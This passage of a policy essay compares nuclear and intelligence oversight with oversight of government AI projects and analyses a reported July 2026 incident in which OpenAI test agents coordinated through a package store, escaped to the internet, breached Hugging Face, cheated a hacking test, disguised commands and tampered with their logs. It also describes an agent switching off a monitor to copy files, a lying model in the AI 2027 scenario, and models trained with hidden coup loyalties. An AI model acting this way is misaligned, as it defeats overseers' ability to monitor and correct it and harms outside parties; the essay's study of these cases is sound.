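Secrecy has not prevented outside review in either country. Outside engineers with security clearances have worked inside American nuclear weapons plants for more than three decades, and British judges read the spy agencies' warrant applications every working day. Anyone who argues that only insiders can safely see secret AI systems would therefore need to explain how AI differs from warhead assembly and interception.

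A reviewer's power to issue binding orders makes a large difference when an agency resists. A British minister who ignored a commissioner would have no valid warrant, and the officers who carried out the interception would risk prosecution. An energy secretary who ignores the safety board faces at most a critical report to Congress. Advice can still work well when both sides want it to, and according to the board, the department cooperated fully for most of three decades. That cooperation ended when the department's leaders decided that the board was exceeding its remit.

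British judges can have the power to refuse warrants partly because they decide the fairly narrow question of whether a minister reasonably found a warrant necessary and proportionate. They do not run MI5's investigations. A reviewer who could close a warhead plant would affect the whole nuclear arsenal, which helps explain why Congress limited the board to advice.

Fines are a weaker tool against a government than against a company, since taxpayers rather than shareholders pay them. They still take money from the budget of the department at fault and require its managers to explain the loss to Congress. In Britain, the commissioner can fine someone up to £50,000 for unlawful interception that was not deliberate, but not if the person was trying to carry out a warrant, an exception that covers nearly all of what the intelligence agencies do.

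The US bill S. 4656 would give cleared members of Congress notice of AI incidents, but it would not create anything like the board's resident inspectors or the judges' power to refuse.

### Radioactive waste and model behaviour

The nuclear comparison has an important weakness, because secrecy delayed the discovery of contamination but could not remove the evidence. Martell found plutonium from Rocky Flats in soil samples taken outside the fence, without clearance or permission. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and regulators can still drill wells at Hanford to track leaks that began decades ago.

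An AI agent may leave nothing comparable for outsiders to sample. Suppose an agent on a classified network switches off a monitor for ten minutes, copies some files and switches the monitor back on. The only evidence may be log entries, which the agency could delete under an ordinary storage policy or the agent could alter if it had the necessary access.

Models are easier to inspect than waste in one way, because an agency can save an exact copy of a model's weights for an inspector to test years later. But the same weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or data, and sampling makes the outputs partly random. A model may also behave well when it detects that it is being tested. The inspector would need the logs and the surrounding software as well as the weights, and an agency that updates its systems often might keep none of them.

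Interception is a closer match in this respect, because copying an email does not change the original and so leaves no trace for its writer to find. Britain's system therefore relies on prior approval, records that the agencies must keep for inspectors, and a duty to report errors. A similar system for government AI would require a reviewer's approval before an agency gave a model new access, logs that the model could not edit, and saved copies of each version in use. The MI5 case shows that even with these safeguards, inspectors can miss a problem inside a large computer system for years.

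British judges also apply a settled legal test and can read the minister's reasons. No equally settled test exists for whether a model will stay under control, and an official could certify a model as safe in good faith without knowing what it had learned. The safety board is better suited to this kind of problem because its engineers examine machinery instead of relying on the operator's judgement. A reviewer for AI would need that kind of technical staff and the British judges' power to refuse, which neither country has yet combined.

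Waste from the weapons plants spread slowly enough that regulation could arrive late and still do some good. Hanford's tanks have leaked for decades, but emptying each one reduces the danger. An AI model that copied itself to machines outside its operators' control might be impossible to recover, so fines and annual reports would come too late for that failure. The reports could still reveal smaller failures that came before it.

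## What follows if the government is the least-constrained developer

A government that regulates companies but exempts its own agencies would become the least-constrained developer in the country if it trained a frontier model. No government has publicly trained one. The fear is that safety rules for companies would then push the most dangerous work into government agencies, where outsiders can see the least of it.

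The case for fearing an exempt government project rests on several claims, some much better supported than others. A model can acquire goals that nobody intended, whoever owns it. Controls slow the developers they bind, so an exempt project gains ground. Researchers, chips and trained models can then move to the exempt project, and because it works in secret, outsiders cannot catch its mistakes.

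### Ownership, speed and movement

A defence ministry that trained models the way companies do would also face reward hacking. Developers reward models for completing tasks, and a model can learn to earn the reward in a way its trainers did not intend. OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the cases it has found but admits that some still slip through (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If the ministry built hacking tools, it would probably also remove the model's refusals, which are a layer of protection.

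Ownership affects how safe a model is, because the owner designs the tasks, watches the logs and decides which networks the model can reach. A careful ministry could therefore be safer than a careless company running an identical model.

Some controls slow a developer more than others. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes up the time of lawyers and safety staff but hardly delays training. Tighter containment slows research more. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its new restrictions on research infrastructure came "at the cost of research velocity". A project that skips such precautions will move faster until it has an accident of its own, which would also cause delays. OpenAI had to deactivate the research model that led the attack.

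The claim that resources would move to the exempt project is the weakest, because no such move has happened with AI. A reporting requirement will not make engineers leave companies for the Energy Department. A pause or a strict licensing system might, because it would leave companies with idle chips and staff. The closest precedent is the superpowers' move to underground nuclear testing after the 1963 test ban, but the same governments ran the tests before and after, so nobody had to change employers.

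Models would be the easiest to move to the government, since a copy of the weights fits on a few disks. The government could buy or requisition chips. People would be harder to move, because many leading researchers are foreign citizens who could not quickly get a security clearance, and some would refuse military work. Displacement is therefore a serious objection to a pause that binds only companies, but a minor one to the laws that American states have passed so far.

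The claim about secrecy is easier to test, because one company's loss of control over its agents became public in unusual detail.

### What disclosure added after the Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, with no internet access beyond an internal store of software packages. Some tasks were impossible, and on 8 July an agent with one of them found a way to leave messages for other agents in the package store. Hundreds of others joined in. They broke out to the internet through a flaw in the store's software that its maker did not know about, and from there into Hugging Face's servers.

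Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attackers had touched its data. An internal alert went off two days later. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to cheat by getting the answers to the test. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how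 the scoring program worked, because they feared it would detect their cheating.

The corrected motive matters to anyone who has to oversee such systems. The agents broke a rule by stealing an answer sheet, and they also tried to defeat the check on whether they had broken it, partly by tampering with the records of their own actions. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had disguised one command as another. The examples were small tests and easy to notice, and according to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Still, an inspector relying only on an agent's transcript would have had reason to worry.

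OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. It revealed that the company had missed several warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agents' behaviour first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, and that the company concluded it was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

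These admissions rest largely on OpenAI's word. OpenAI set the dates and questions for the outside investigation, which did not cover the company's safeguards, response or plans to prevent a repeat. The three investigators spent six days on its premises. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to its models. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted keeping in mind, as they drafted and edited, that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. According to Forlini, OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents.

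One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the investigation called its terms extremely restrictive and asked for the access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. METR has since urged independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

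One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot" and warned that it might be the last. The description is a fair reading of the evidence, but one incident cannot support the forecast.

### What a classified project would have disclosed

Suppose an intelligence agency had run the same test with the same models. If its network had no physical connection to the internet, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face, which is an advantage of classified systems. But a unit that conducts hacking operations needs some route to outside computers, and agents in its test environment might find it.

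If the agents had got out, Hugging Face would still have detected them and would probably have announced the attack, because an agency cannot classify what a private victim sees on its own servers. The public would have learned that AI agents had attacked the company, but might never have learned whose they were.

The law would not have required the agency to disclose the breach publicly. California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report it either, because nobody was injured. OpenAI had other reasons to disclose it, since it has customers and business partners and Hugging Face was already investigating. An agency would have had weaker reasons, and agencies are used to keeping secrets. American intelligence agencies must, however, report significant failures to the congressional intelligence committees, so a few cleared legislators might have learned of the breach.

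Secrecy would have left other users of the package software exposed to its flaw. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker, along with others its models had found, so that the maker could fix them for every user. American agencies that discover such flaws decide through an internal review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for spying. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware used that tool to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

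Outside investigators would also have taken much longer to start work at a government agency. Staff from METR and Redwood began work at OpenAI eight days after it claimed responsibility, but a security clearance normally takes months. An agency could avoid this delay by clearing a team in advance.

Agencies can also disclose more than they usually do. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs a confidential investigation, so that witnesses speak frankly, and normally a separate one whose report it publishes. An agency could do the same after an AI incident and leave the technical details of its network out of the public report.

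Incidents that stay inside a laboratory are harder for outsiders to learn about. OpenAI's agents had been sending each other unauthorised messages since May without harming any outsider. If that had happened in a classified laboratory and gone no further, nobody outside would have heard of it, and other developers could not have checked their own systems for the same behaviour. Companies can also keep such incidents quiet, as OpenAI's delay shows, but their former employees can usually talk about them with much less fear of prison.

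Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's first announcement that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He has a commercial interest in this view because his business depends on openness. In this case the facts support him, since his staff stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

### An illustration with invented figures

Simple arithmetic shows how an exempt project changes the total risk. Suppose each developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model over some period if it is under safety controls, and a 10 per cent chance if it is not. These figures are invented, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the real ones. Suppose also that an accident at one developer does not change the chance of an accident at another. The chance that at least one developer loses control is then one minus the chance that all of them avoid it.

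| Developers | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies under controls | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| The same four, plus a state project under the same controls | 1 − 0.95⁵ | 22.6% |
| The same four, plus an exempt state project | 1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.90 | 26.7% |
| Four companies without controls | 1 − 0.90⁴ | 34.4% |
| The same four without controls, plus an exempt state project | 1 − 0.90⁵ | 41.0% |

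Adding an exempt state project to four regulated companies raises the total risk by about eight percentage points. Half of that increase comes from having a fifth developer and half from the exemption, so binding the state project to the same controls would remove only the half due to the exemption.

A law that controls companies is worth keeping even if the government exempts itself. With five developers and no controls on anyone, the total is 41.0 per cent. Controls on the companies alone cut it to 26.7 per cent, more than three-quarters of the reduction from controlling all five.

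The same arithmetic favours a state project that replaces the companies instead of joining them. Four unregulated companies have a combined risk of 34.4 per cent, so a single state project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. To be safer than four regulated companies, its risk would have to be below 18.5 per cent. An exempt project with a 10 per cent risk would be safer in both cases.

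Displacement can therefore raise or lower the total risk. If controls drove one of the four regulated companies to close and its staff joined a new exempt project, the total would rise from 18.5 to 22.8 per cent. If all four closed and the state took over all development, it would fall to 10 per cent. The second result holds only if the state project's risk stays at 10 per cent after it absorbs the companies' chips and researchers. That risk would probably rise, because a larger project would build more capable models sooner.

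Independence is also a doubtful assumption, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in a common training technique might cause several to fail at once. In the extreme case, where the regulated companies would fail only when the exempt project also failed, the total risk would equal that of the riskiest developer. It would be 5 per cent for the four regulated companies and 10 per cent with the exempt project added, so the exemption would double the risk. Four unregulated companies would also be no more dangerous than one state project at 10 per cent, and the arithmetical case for replacing them would disappear.

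An exempt project could also raise the risk from other developers without having an accident itself. If it pulled ahead, companies would ask legislators to loosen their rules so they could compete. If legislators agreed and each company's risk rose from 5 to 6 per cent, the total risk would rise from 26.7 to 29.7 per cent, an increase nearly as large as the exemption's direct effect.

### Government control in *AI 2027*

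Forecasts of government control are more detailed than the evidence about it and should be considered separately. The best known is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-writers published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates AI research and builds a superintelligence within about a year. In July 2025, Kokotajlo and his co-writers pushed back their median date for a key early step by a year and a half, but the story's politics are more relevant here than its dates.

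In *AI 2027*, the government gets involved in stages. After China steals one of OpenBrain's models, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. The company's contract with the Pentagon then requires security clearances. OpenBrain dismisses or sidelines some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety, the last group because officials fear they might leak. The UK's AI Security Institute learns nothing about the newest models because OpenBrain had promised only to share models before deployment and defined deployment as external release, an exclusion by definition much like those in real laws.

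OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their latest model is misaligned. The public finds out when a whistleblower gives a memo to *The New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee is divided because the evidence is inconclusive and China is two months behind. Its members must decide whether to slow down, and they also stand to lose power if they do.

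The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, the government spreads the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the committee votes six to four to slow down and brings in dozens of outside researchers, who help prove that the model has been lying. The president uses the Defense Production Act to take computing power from five rival companies, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 per cent. The project then builds an obedient superintelligence that answers to the committee.

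State control does both good and harm in *AI 2027*. It improves security and makes it possible to stop development. It also removes the employees most likely to raise the alarm, and the slowdown happens only because the attempt to prevent leaks fails. The government adds outside experts after the scandal, though it could have done so from the start. The better ending leaves a small committee in control of the world's most powerful technology, which the scenario treats as a danger in itself. Committee members agree to make their conversations with the AI visible to one another so that none can plot alone. *AI 2027* states that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. In July 2026 Thomas Larsen, one of its writers, joined a call for a verified slowdown among several companies in several countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

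A story cannot show that a real committee would vote this way, and the writers made choices that other forecasters would not. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) notes that several companies were close together at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. With no clear leader, a president would have more trouble choosing which company to build a national project around. A commenter on that scenario also named a competent US government as one of the assumptions in question. This criticism seems more important, because the good ending needs officials to understand technical evidence under extreme pressure and to choose the slower option by two votes.

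### Coups with the help of AI

Besides causing accidents, an unconstrained state project could build AI that is too obedient. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, and that their refusal has often stopped attempts. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

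The paper describes a few ways someone might use AI to stage a coup. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone who controlled training could give a model hidden loyalties, which it would carry into every agency that used it and pass to the models it helped to build. A small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack. A head of state, a general or a company executive might do any of these things, so the paper is not an argument for leaving AI to the private sector. It recommends that governments avoid centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and that they design any centralised project to resist a coup.

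Safety rules for companies would do little to stop an exempt agency from building a military model trained to follow every order from the president, and such a model might fully satisfy the agency's tests for control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But as the Anthropic dispute has shown, the Pentagon regards a supplier's built-in refusals as a risk to its operations. A refusal to help with a coup is a much easier limit to accept than a ban on autonomous weapons, though a commander would still have to trust the model to tell a coup from a lawful operation.

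The paper's argument is also a forecast. It depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials on a large scale, which nobody has built, and past coups offer limited guidance about such AI. Its proposal to buy military AI from several suppliers also conflicts with the hope that a single project would reduce racing.

Readers disagreed about what a coup would mean for loss of control. One participant in the paper's online discussion suggested that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment was working, since the AI systems would have handed power to whoever gave the order. They also thought that an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to supervise it. If that is right, misuse and loss of control are more closely linked in a secret state project than elsewhere.

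### Security, competition and elections

Defenders of a state project reply that it would be more secure, face fewer rivals and answer to voters.

The security reply is strong on theft. Better security also helps with containment, because a network that limits what a spy can send out limits what a model can send out too. OpenAI's package store was the sort of opening that a good security team would look for. But the intelligence agencies have sometimes failed to keep their own secrets, as with the stolen Windows tool and the Snowden leaks. Their staff are also trained mainly to look for hostile people, and experience with insider threats only partly prepares them for a model with legitimate access that quietly alters its own logs.

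Having fewer rivals reduces accidents to the extent that competition causes them, and in the invented figures the reduction is large. But accidents have other causes too. OpenAI's report on the July breach describes poor monitoring and agents that were given impossible tasks and a great deal of time, and a monopoly could make both mistakes. A national project would also still have foreign rivals, and its leaders would probably hear about them every day.

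The best reply in principle is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a project's funding, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A government that moved AI development from company executives to democratic control would have a good claim to fewer outside constraints. However, that claim depends on what voters and legislators can find out. In *AI 2027*, Congress begins to ask questions only after a newspaper publishes the leaked memo. Real legislators would depend on similar leaks unless the project had to report its failures to them.

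Telling a cleared committee about a model's escape attempt would put little burden on the project, and the committee could then decide whether to hold back money for the next training run. A duty to report would be harder to accept if it came with a power to halt the project, because a halt might let a foreign competitor catch up. Supporters of a state project would have to show that the delay would do more harm than the accident a halt might prevent, and the size of both harms is unknown.
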